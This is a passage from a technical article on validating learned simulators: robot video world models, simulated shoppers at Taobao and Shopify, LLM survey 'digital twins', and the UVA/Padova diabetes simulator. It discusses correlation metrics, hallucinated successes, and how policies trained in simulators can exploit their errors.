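| With noise of 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The video model underrated the policy it had seen in training and overrated the noisy versions, whose movements were unfamiliar. Quevedo and colleagues stress that it still ranked the four task groups and the three noisy policies correctly. But it misranked the original policy against its noisy copies. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA succeeded about two times in three in LIBERO but scored 42 percent in the video model. The least noisy copy scored higher, at 50 percent, though it almost always failed in LIBERO. The estimates are rough enough that the 8-point difference could be chance, but a usable simulator should detect a true gap of almost 60 points.

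In the later version, *WorldGym* (2026), Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues ran three general-purpose policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, in simulation, starting from single photographs of real scenes. The policies' simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.78 with their success rates on real robots.

### Correlation and rank violations

Researchers in this field mostly validate a simulator with two numbers. Write $s_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$, $\hat s_i$ for its simulated success rate, and $K$ for the number of policies. The Pearson correlation is

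$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat s_i - \bar{\hat s})^2}}$$

where a bar means the average over policies. It equals 1 if a plot of simulated against real success rates is a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

The other number is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \max_{j \ne i} v_{ij}$$

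Here $v_{ij}$ is the real performance gap $|s_i - s_j|$ if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. For each policy, MMRV finds the ranking mistake with the largest real gap, so swapping two policies that perform about equally well in reality adds almost nothing to the score.

In the next table, one hypothetical simulator overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points. Another predicts the success rates of three policies exactly but reverses the order of the best two.

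| | Real success | Inflated simulator | Swapping simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Policy B | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Policy C | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Policy D | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Policy E | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average error | | 20 points | 4 points |

The inflated simulator scores better on both measures. That is fair if the laboratory only wants the best of the five policies, since the inflated simulator correctly ranks E first, while the swapping one ranks D first. But relying on the inflated simulator is dangerous if the laboratory will deploy any policy that succeeds at least 85 percent of the time, because E appears to pass easily in simulation but fails in three out of ten real attempts.

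A lenient judge can cause this kind of inflation. If its error rates are modest and the same for every policy, then under the formula for World-Gymnast's judge, the score rises linearly with the true success rate, so the correlation between them stays at 1.

Correlation also depends on which policies the researchers include. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.95. If the policies are similar and their success rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation for the same simulator will be about 0.45. Including a few very weak policies will therefore make a simulator look better than it would in a test of similar policies, and laboratories usually have to choose between similar policies.

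### What six policies can establish

The best-documented recent result is in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). Their video model, HF-WM, predicted the results of six general-purpose policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. Each policy had the same 90 sessions, for 540 in total, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.983, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, and MMRV was 0.002. That MMRV comes entirely from two policies that tied in simulation but differed by one success in 90 on real robots, since 1/90 divided by six policies is about 0.002.

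The 540 sessions make the six success rates fairly precise, but the correlation still has only six points behind it. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{K-3}$. For HF-WM, $z$ is 2.37 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95 percent interval for $z$ runs from 1.24 to 3.50. Converted back to a correlation, that is 0.84 to 0.998.

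Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the six policies as a random sample, and they vary less than one would expect of six policies. The rank correlations that Tu and colleagues report, 0.956 and 0.929, imply that three of the six were within one success of each other on the real robots.

The test was also easier than WorldGym's in one way, because HF-WM received the first image of a session and the actions recorded in it, so the policies never reacted to the images HF-WM generated. In WorldGym, a wrong image can lead the policy to a wrong action, which makes the next image even less realistic. Replaying recorded actions prevents this, but somebody has to run the policy on a real robot first to get them, which is the work the simulator was meant to save. The actions can also reveal the result. For example, if a robot drops a block and reaches for it again, the record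 includes a second grasp.

Replay may help explain the very small average error. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate will vary by about 5 points between sets of 90 sessions through luck alone. HF-WM was exposed to little of that luck because it started from the same scenes and followed the same movements.

In the harder version of this test, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let 18 policies act on images generated by PlayWorld, a video model from Princeton University. The tasks included putting a carrot into a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. They ran each policy 50 times in the simulator and 20 times on the robot. The correlation between simulator and robot results was 0.88, with a Fisher interval of 0.69 to 0.95. This interval overlaps with HF-WM's, so the two results don't show which simulator is better.

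Noise in the real measurements must account for some of PlayWorld's shortfall. A success rate from 20 attempts has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. If the 18 true success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect simulator would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.9 in this experiment, so PlayWorld may have been close to the best achievable score.

Other 2026 results are as high as HF-WM's. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena ranking (interval 0.94 to 0.998), from 4,188 simulated runs of eight policies. More runs of the same policies would not narrow the interval much. Runway's study of its own model, *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, reports a correlation of 0.986 and an MMRV of 0 for a subset of RoboArena policies, using human judges. Across the full set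 of eight policies, the judges correctly identified the best and worst but swapped some similar ones in between. Runway notes that it tested the ranking and not the success rates.

### Failed grasps that end in success

People usually record robots to teach them a task, so most recordings show the task going well. A video model that has rarely seen a gripper close without catching the object tends to show the object rising anyway. Yin and colleagues call this hallucinated success, and it was the most common error in their comparison models trained on human-collected data. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* also describes this fault, using the term "self-correcting" for video models that turn failures into successes.

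Some failures are probably more likely than others to turn into successes, which could change the ranking. A policy that just misses the block will probably benefit more than one that never reaches for it, so a clumsy policy could score higher than a cautious one that actually succeeds more often. If every failure had the same chance of turning into a success, the scores would rise but the ranking would stay the same, as with the lenient judge.

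In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. They altered recorded arm movements to create 160 test cases, many of which should have ended in failure, and asked three people to look for errors in the generated videos. After ordinary training, 48 percent of their model's videos contained an implausible interaction, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The researchers then trained a separate model on people's annotations of faulty videos. When they used its scores as a reward for the video model, the share fell to 6 percent.

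They also checked whether this improved the scoring of policies. Four policies each attempted three two-armed tasks in an easy and a hard version, ten times per combination, and people judged the generated videos. DreamTrue's success rates were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model. Lines fitted to the results suggest that a policy that never succeeded would score about 9 percent in the baseline and almost zero in DreamTrue. DreamTrue counted a total of nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few in others, so its errors nearly cancelled overall.

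The "real" outcomes in this test came from RoboTwin 2.0, a hand-built simulator that also supplied some of DreamTrue's training data. The test shows that a learned simulator can reproduce the successes and failures of a hand-built one. A real block can slip in ways that RoboTwin 2.0 doesn't model, and DreamTrue's success rates could be wrong in those cases without this test revealing it.

Yin and colleagues took the more direct approach of recording real failures. A vision-language model proposes tasks, and a general-purpose policy attempts them. Small changes in the wording of an instruction make the policy behave quite differently, so the robot knocks over, drops and misses objects. It can run for eight hours without supervision, including overnight, and the researchers collected 30 hours of this play. They compared models trained on six hours of play with models trained on six hours of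 human demonstrations. On missed grasps, the image error was 0.066 for the models trained on play and 0.080 for those trained on demonstrations, where lower is better. Testing only on successful runs would have hidden most of this difference, because the errors there were 0.082 and 0.084.

Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM to simulate failures without any new recordings. They changed recorded movements, for example by opening the gripper too early, and had the model generate several videos of what would follow. They rewarded the model for videos that matched the movements and looked physically possible. Before this training, it could show a cup hanging in the air after the gripper let go. When they rewarded only physical plausibility, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or plausible movements that did not follow the robot's commands. They also gave every robot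 video the same text description, because they found that a model given a description of the task could show the task happening regardless of the robot's actions.

A judge can also mistake failures for successes. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 48 recordings of real robots. It recognised all 24 successes but also passed 6 of the 24 failures. With so few recordings, the true share of failures it passes could be anywhere from about 10 to 47 percent. These errors add to the video model's hallucinated successes, and both make a policy look better than it is.

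### Two sampling steps and a reversed ranking

Scardecchia and Yang also found that generating video in fewer steps to save computer time can change which policy wins. Their video models start each frame as random noise and remove the noise over several steps. Their experiments normally use ten steps, and using two takes about a fifth of the computation.

One study repeated WorldGym's comparison with real robots for five versions of a video model, using the same three policies on 17 tasks. All five versions predict compressed codes and turn them back into images. The compression was trained to reproduce images accurately and, in two of the versions, also to make the codes easier to predict from one frame to the next. The table gives each version's correlation with real success over all 51 combinations of policy and task.

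| How the compression was trained | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no further training | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Accurate images | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Accurate images, with an earlier frame as a guide | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus recovering the action from two codes | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus predicting the next code | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With two steps, the first three versions ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. The last two ranked them correctly. These correlations are lower than HF-WM's partly because they are calculated from results on individual tasks, where errors don't average out as they do in a policy's overall success rate.

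When the three weaker versions went from ten steps to two, the correlation across tasks within each policy changed by at most 0.14. These versions still predicted roughly which tasks would be hard for a given policy, but their comparisons between policies were wrong. A laboratory that tested the two-step setting on OpenVLA alone would have missed the reversal and had no reason to reject the setting.

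Image quality also gave little indication of how well a version's scores would match real success. At two steps, the versions in the third and last rows had similar image errors, 0.198 and 0.177, but their correlations with real success were 0.15 and 0.67. This agrees with the main finding of *GigaWorld-1* that consistency over long rollouts and control by the robot's actions matter more for scoring policies than short-term visual realism. Scardecchia and Yang trained each version only once for this comparison, so the smaller differences at ten steps may be due to chance. The fall at two steps is much larger, and it appeared again when they trained one of the image-only versions for twice as long.

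### Why a good scorer can be a bad trainer

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates shows that a simulator is accurate for the policies in the test and probably for others like them, but training produces policies unlike them. For example, a simulator might show a successful lift whenever the gripper closes within two centimetres of a block. If the existing policies either grasp the block properly or miss it by more than that, the simulator will score all of them correctly, with a correlation of 1. But a policy trained in this simulator would score no higher for getting closer than two centimetres, so it could reach a simulated success rate of 100 percent and never pick up a real block.

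Yin and colleagues found that training a policy inside the PlayWorld simulator raised its success rate on a real robot by up to 65 percent. When they instead used a simulator trained on human demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit failures that the simulator did not detect, and its real success rate fell.

A modest correlation doesn't rule out useful training, since World-Gymnast improved a real robot arm through practice in WorldGym. Training depends on whether the simulator favors better behavior at each step of the search, which a comparison of finished policies doesn't measure. Tu and colleagues tried a mild form of optimisation in which HF-WM predicted the results of four candidate movements and another model chose the most promising. On 90 tasks in LIBERO, success rose from 27.8 to 30.0 percent, which is two more tasks if the robot attempted each one once. This result isn't directly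 comparable with the RoboArena test because the setting was different, but distinguishing four similar movements by one policy is harder than ranking six different policies.

To catch policies that exploit the simulator, engineers can test every newly trained policy on the real robot and add the result to the comparison. A real attempt at these tasks takes minutes at most. PlayWorld's validation needed 360 real attempts, which would take 12 hours at two minutes each. Engineers can therefore discover an exploit the same day, record the failures and retrain the video model on them.

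For a heart drug, each point in the correlation between simulated and real outcomes requires a completed trial like ORION-4, and a treatment policy trained in the simulator would require another such trial.

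## Simulated shoppers at Taobao and simulated users built from language models

Online shops wait longer for results than robot laboratories, but not as long as drug companies. They usually judge a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old or new version and compares what they do. If visitors add something to the basket in 9.5 percent of sessions, detecting a rise to 10 percent by the usual statistical standards takes about 55,000 sessions for each version, or eight weeks for a shop with 2,000 sessions a day. Measuring the change's effect on how many customers still shop there a year later takes a full year.

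A/B tests also cost money, because half of the visitors see a version that may put them off. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) also lists engineering time as a cost, which adds up at a company that runs thousands of tests a year. According to *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), the costs push shop owners towards small, safe changes. With simulated customers, a shop could discard bad ideas before any real customer saw them, or train a ranking system by trial and error.

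### Virtual Taobao

Taobao is one of China's largest online shops. When a customer searches, its search engine sorts the matching goods and shows a page of them. The customer then buys, turns to the next page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of these customers and trained a ranking policy in it. The policy's action is a list of numbers that sets how the engine sorts the goods, and its reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

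The simulator first needs customers. Shi and colleagues generated them with a pair of competing neural networks, a generator that produces artificial customers and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Used alone, this method mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer. Their version, GAN-SD, therefore trains the generator to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(V(G(z))) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V(G(z))\,\|\,V(x))\big]$$

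Here $G(z)$ is an artificial customer made from random noise $z$, $x$ is a real customer, $D$ is the discriminator's score for realism, and $V$ is the type of customer. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is higher when the generator spreads its output over more types, and the KL term measures how far the generator's mix of types is from the real mix.

Suppose 70 percent of real customers are of one type, 20 percent of another and 10 percent of a third. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1, as in the paper, the two added terms total −0.36 for a generator that makes only the most common type, 0.80 for one that matches the real mix, and 0.94 for one that produces a mix of 52, 28 and 20 percent. On their own, the terms would therefore produce too many rare customers, and the discriminator has to correct this. The resulting mix seems to have been about right, since the proportions by spending power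 and by search category in a million generated customers were close to the real ones.

The simulator also has to predict how customers respond to rankings. Behavior cloning, the simplest approach, learns to reproduce each recorded response separately, and it can fail when a new policy creates situations that the records don't cover. Shi and colleagues' alternative, MAIL, imitates the customers and the search engine together:

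1. GAN-SD supplies a customer with a search request.
2. The imitation engine chooses a ranking, and the imitation customer buys, turns the page or leaves.
3. A discriminator learns to distinguish these simulated sessions from recorded ones.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both imitations, rewarding them for behavior that the discriminator mistakes for real.

The imitation engine changes throughout training, so the imitation customer has to respond plausibly to many rankings. After training, the customer is kept and a new ranking policy replaces the engine.

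Shi and colleagues first ran a random ranking policy on part of Taobao's live traffic, which produced about 400 million records. Because the engine chose its actions at random, these records, unlike those from hospitals, were free of confounding.

### Keeping the ranking policy near the records

Even so, a powerful learning algorithm could do well in Virtual Taobao and badly on the real site. Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was most accurate for policies similar to the one behind the records. Most recorded actions were short, in the sense that their numbers were close to zero, so the researchers reduced the reward for long ones:

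$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\|a\| - \mu,\,0\}}$$

They called this the action norm constraint, or ANC, and set $\rho$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.01. A purchase after an action of length 0.01 or less earns the full reward of 1, and a purchase after an action of length 1.01 earns half. The longer action is worth taking only if it at least doubles the simulated chance of a sale. ANC serves the same purpose as MOPO's penalty but doesn't need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. It works only because the recorded actions cluster around zero. If they clustered elsewhere, short actions could be as rare in the data as long ones.

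On the real site, the policy trained with ANC brought in more sales than one trained by the same algorithm without it. Since both policies were trained in the same simulator, this is direct evidence that the policy trained without ANC had exploited the simulator.

The offline tests are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's records, then ran it in simulators built from records a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. With behavior cloning instead of MAIL, the advantage shrank faster, and after a month the policy did worse than random ranking. This suggests that MAIL captured something lasting about the customers. But the later customers were simulated too, so the tests would have missed any mistake the simulators shared.

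The live A/B tests compared the policy trained in Virtual Taobao with two policies that learned directly from the records. One copied the actions that had preceded purchases, and the other also learned to avoid actions that had not. Customers bought something on 9.6 percent of pages with the first of these, 9.8 percent with the second and 10.1 percent with the Virtual Taobao policy, which also raised revenue by more than 2 percent.

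A policy can therefore learn something useful about real shoppers from simulated ones, but the two baselines were not very strong. Copying by regression averages the successful actions, and the average of two very different rankings that both sell well may not sell well itself. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the random records would have better tested whether the simulator was necessary. The paper also doesn't compare the new policy with Taobao's usual ranking.

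Virtual Taobao can't help with slower outcomes such as retention, because it replaces each simulated customer who leaves with a new one. No customer ever returns, so the simulator would not penalize a ranking that annoyed customers into shopping elsewhere the next month. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the engine's actions also have no effect on what a user does in the next round, and that the simulator represents goods only as lists of 27 numbers, not as specific items. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (2022) still uses tests in Virtual Taobao, rather than on real customers, as its "online" evaluation, even though a policy could do well in them by exploiting the simulator.

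### Fifty redesigned storefronts

Taobao's simulated customers respond to a list of numbers and cannot react to a new page layout, but a language model can take the page itself as input. Shopify, which hosts online shops, built SimGym, which uses such models to test redesigns before real customers see them.

SimGym first sorts a shop's past visits into five groups by behavior, such as how long people browse and how much they spend. It uses these groups to create profiles of simulated shoppers, with scores for traits such as price sensitivity and interest in ethical products. Each shopper also gets a type of product to look for. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main test, then plays the shopper in a real browser. It receives a screenshot and a text outline of each page and decides what to click.

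Li and colleagues ran SimGym on 50 shops in 16 countries that had already A/B tested a redesign on real customers. The shopper profiles came from different visits than those in the A/B tests. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers produced a prediction in about five minutes. The table shows how often the simulation correctly predicted whether the redesign would raise or lower the share of sessions in which people put something in the basket, and how well it predicted the size of the change. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

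| Version of the simulated shopper | Direction correct | Correlation with real change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% (66 to 87) | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.72) |
| No screenshots | 70% (58 to 82) | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.68) |
| No profile, only a shopping goal | 44% (32 to 56) | 0.02 (−0.26 to 0.30) |
| No memory of earlier pages | 42% (30 to 54) | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) |

Without a profile or a memory, the simulation did no better than guessing. Many of the shoppers without a memory kept repeating the same steps. The complete version's accuracy levelled off at about 300 shoppers per shop, so adding more would not have helped much.

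An accuracy of 77 percent is enough for screening. If half of 100 redesigns are improvements and the simulation is equally accurate for good and bad ones, it will predict that 50 are improvements and be right about 38 or 39 of them. A shop that tested only those 50 would find more winners per test but would discard 11 or 12 good ideas. Skipping the live test would be riskier, because nearly one in four of the selected redesigns would do harm. The value of 77 percent accuracy also depends on how many redesigns succeed anyway. If 70 percent did, always predicting success would be right 70 percent of the time.

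Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) reported 69 percent and a correlation of 0.64 for 20 shops in an earlier *SimGym* paper. They compared how often people put something in the basket before and after each shop changed its design. They excluded shops with obvious disruptions such as promotions, but other events could still have affected the results. With only 20 shops, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.84, so the lower figure in the larger study doesn't indicate that the system got worse.

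### Effects that are too large or too small

Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, tested the idea on 67 past experiments with advertising banners. They paired each of 1,000 simulated users with a real customer from the experiment and asked a general-purpose language model whether that person would click. Every simulated user saw both banners, which can't be arranged cleanly with real people. This removed the chance differences that arise when different people see each banner.

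The simulation got the direction right 70 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. Even a perfect simulation would have missed some, because about a third of the real experiments were inconclusive and their measured direction was close to random. The predicted effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Hut and Masoero also used the predictions to decide whether to launch the banner, reject it or call the result inconclusive. These decisions matched the real ones 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

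To correct the size, they had the model predict how often the same customers clicked before the experiment, compared the predictions with their actual clicks, and fitted a curve that converts simulated click rates into real ones. In 16 experiments, the correction cut the squared error about 77-fold, but most banners had almost no effect, so predicting zero for every banner would also give a small error. The correction is also fitted to customers who all saw the old banner, so it can capture how often people click but not how they respond to a change.

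Simulated effects can also be too small. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a language model's raw predictions recovered only 39 percent of the real effect in a public archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. A company therefore can't reduce every simulated effect by the same fraction. It has to estimate the right correction from a similar experiment with real people.

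Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, treat the model's answer as a marker, much as doctors treat a blood test. Write $Y^*$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for what the person does, and $X$ for the person's background. From an experiment with real people, estimate

$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x,\, Y^* = y^*]$$

and then predict the effect of a change as the average of $\mu$ for simulated users who see the new version minus its average for those who see the old one. Suppose real people click 6 percent of the time when the model answers yes for them and 4 percent when it answers no. If a new headline raises the share of yes answers from 30 to 50 percent, the predicted effect is 20 percent of the 2-point difference, or 0.4 points. The raw answers would have predicted 20 points.

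This correction works under two conditions. Surrogacy means that the model's answer captures everything about the change that matters to people, so those for whom the model answers yes click 6 percent of the time whichever headline they see. Comparability means that the 6 and 4 percent rates still hold for the users in the new simulation. On the Upworthy data, a flexible version of the correction closed the gap. Random variation in the model's answers can itself make the corrected effect too small, so Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several answers per user, and five to ten are often enough.

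### Digital twins of survey respondents

A simulation can predict the average effect of a redesign without predicting what any one person will do. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) tested language models on 31,865 real shopping sessions. Models given only written instructions predicted the shopper's next action 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for a model trained on real clicks.

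Surveys allow a closer comparison because researchers can ask a person and a simulation of that person the same questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each person by giving the person's answers to a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main analysis, and asking it to respond as that person in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means that the twin and the person gave identical answers, and the correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

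| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond traits such as age, income and politics. They helped the model rank people, but only weakly. The twins' average answer to a question was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, about as accurate as averaging the answers of eight to ten people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. A model that reasons better may be worse at imitating people's mistakes.

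The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Too little variation can distort the predicted effect of a change even when the simulation gets the average person right. Suppose people buy when their interest passes a threshold, and a redesign raises everyone's interest by a tenth of a standard deviation. If about 10 percent of people bought before, purchases rise by 1.8 points, but a simulation with half the real standard deviation predicts a rise of only 0.4. If half of people bought before, the real rise is 4 points and the simulation predicts 8. Too little variation can therefore make effects look too small or too large, which may partly explain why the Amazon and Upworthy errors went in opposite directions.

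Peng and colleagues also found that the twins correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong, expressed more trust in other people, and objected less to hiring algorithms. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In *PAARS*, Mansour, Perelli and colleagues list biases towards certain brands and review ratings among the known faults of simulated shoppers. Hut and Masoero warn that a shop that screens its ideas with such shoppers may reject ones that would have helped customers whom the model represents badly.

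Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested simulated survey respondents against a long-running panel of Dutch households in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They built the simulations from answers people gave before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers, with 500 people in each of two tests. On the panel's regular questions, a model given no information about the person matched their exact answer 48 percent of the time, and the best simulated respondents did so 54 percent of the time. The overall spread of answers improved much more, with its distance from the real spread falling from 0.53 to 0.30, where 0 means identical. The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on people with unusual views.

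Other survey data show the same pattern. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the average simulated answer to a question correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. But a simple baseline built on question averages predicted individuals better than the language model did in all four datasets. The baseline needs real answers to the same question, though, and a company that had those would have less need for a simulation.

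### From past experiments to new products

If a model's training data described past experiments, matching their results is weaker evidence that it can predict new ones. Suppose a model predicts 60 percent of unfamiliar experiments correctly but has memorized the results of a quarter of the experiments in the test. It will score 70 percent on the test but only 60 percent on experiments with a new product. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists such memorization among the reasons agreement with human data can mislead.

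Peng and colleagues found signs of it. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one. Shopify's and Amazon's results are safer in this respect than those from Upworthy, whose archive is public, because companies seldom publish their experiments. The Dutch study kept later answers out of the simulated respondents' profiles, but its language models came out years after 2023 and could have learned about changes in public opinion from other sources. Developers can also leak results into a simulator if they keep adjusting it until it matches a fixed set of past tests.

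Even without leaks, a simulator's record of accurate predictions applies only to similar changes. Suppose a redesign makes pages load in one second instead of three. A simulated shopper that receives a screenshot of the finished page doesn't experience the wait, so it will predict no effect, even if it accurately predicted the effects of earlier changes to color and layout. This violates the surrogacy assumption. Persson and colleagues offer a test that can reveal such failures in past experiments, but passing it doesn't prove that surrogacy holds for a new one. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

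Their formula for differences between the old and new users gives only a weak guarantee for untested cases. If the combination of backgrounds and model answers shifts by 5 percent in each group, the worst-case error for a yes-or-no outcome is 20 percentage points, far more than most redesigns could gain. Hut and Masoero also point out that they knew which customers had seen each banner, whereas for a future experiment someone has to predict who will.

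Li and colleagues suggest that a program could propose redesigns automatically and use SimGym to pick the best. If the correlation of 0.55 held, the top-scoring design out of 100 would on average be about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one. But the correlation comes from redesigns that people made for human customers. A program that searched for high scores could find pages that appeal to a language model. For example, a page might say that the product suits the shopper's stated values, and real customers might ignore that statement. Virtual Taobao needed a restraint on its policy for the same reason.

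All of these commercial tests measured clicks, full baskets or purchases, which happen within one visit. Simulated clicks can predict retention only if they predict real clicks and if real clicks predict which customers will still be there next year. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because people may click on a misleading headline and then stop trusting the site. A shop can check the first condition with a live test in a few weeks, but to check the second it would have to follow real customers for a year.

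## Diabetes simulators and insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take it by injection or pump. Too large a dose can cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The effect of insulin dosing on glucose can be measured within a few hours, but its effect on these complications takes years to appear.

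Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the best-known simulator of blood glucose, the fast measure, to develop the artificial pancreas. This device consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a controller that sets the pump's rate from the sensor's readings. The controller is the policy, and it is usually designed to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl).

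### The virtual patient

Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe a simulator with separate models of the patient, the sensor and the pump. The patient model treats the body as a set of compartments, pools in which glucose or insulin mixes evenly. Glucose has two, one for the blood and the tissues that exchange with it quickly ($G_p$) and one for slower tissues such as muscle ($G_t$):

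$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t$$

The liver adds glucose at the rate $EGP$, and digested food adds it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys remove some, $E$, once glucose passes a threshold. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ move glucose between the two pools. The slower tissues use glucose at a rate that depends on insulin:

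$$U_{id} = \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

Here $X$ is the action of insulin, which follows the insulin level in the blood after a delay. Insulin also reduces the liver's glucose output, after a separate delay. Food passes through two compartments for the stomach and one for the gut, and insulin from the pump has to cross the tissue under the skin before it reaches the blood. These delays make glucose difficult to control. If a controller keeps adding insulin for as long as glucose is high, some of that insulin will act after glucose has already come down.

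The model has 26 free parameters, and each set of values is one virtual patient. The first version had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto et al., 2014) explains that the team had reliable statistics on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. To represent adults with type 1 diabetes, they kept that pattern of variation and shifted the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. They shifted the averages again to create the adolescents, who respond less to insulin than adults, and the children, who respond more.

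Random draws can produce combinations of values that no living person has. The 2013 version therefore rejects some virtual patients, such as those whose glucose would settle below 300 mg/dl without insulin. It also changed the rule for calculating mealtime doses. The average virtual adult needed one unit of insulin for every 10.5 grams of carbohydrate in the first version and one for every 15.9 grams in the second, so the dose for a 50-gram meal fell from about 4.8 units to 3.1. One unit lowers this adult's glucose by about 40 mg/dl according to the second version's rule of thumb, so the difference between the two doses could lower someone's glucose from a normal 120 mg/dl to a dangerous 55.

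### What the regulator accepted

According to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's designers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed on 18 January 2008 that tests in the simulator could replace animal tests of artificial pancreas controllers. On 17 April it allowed a human trial in Virginia on the basis of simulated results alone. The University of Virginia said at the time that the simulator had cut development time from several years to six months.

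Simulation had clear advantages over animal testing. The virtual patients varied more than a small group of animals would, and the program could simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds. Kovatchev's team could also simulate accidents that would be too dangerous to test in people. In one, a faulty pump emptied its reservoir of 300 units, about six days' supply for an average adult, at full speed. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, while the same drop took more than two hours in a very resistant patient. Engineers can use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

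The FDA did not accept simulation in place of human trials, and the designers did not ask it to. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also considered it premature to describe the simulator as FDA-approved, although later papers often do, including *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the FDA's acceptance of both the 2008 and 2013 versions covered only single-meal scenarios. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would be unrealistic because the virtual patient's response to insulin stayed the same all day.

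### Ten years from one meal to one day

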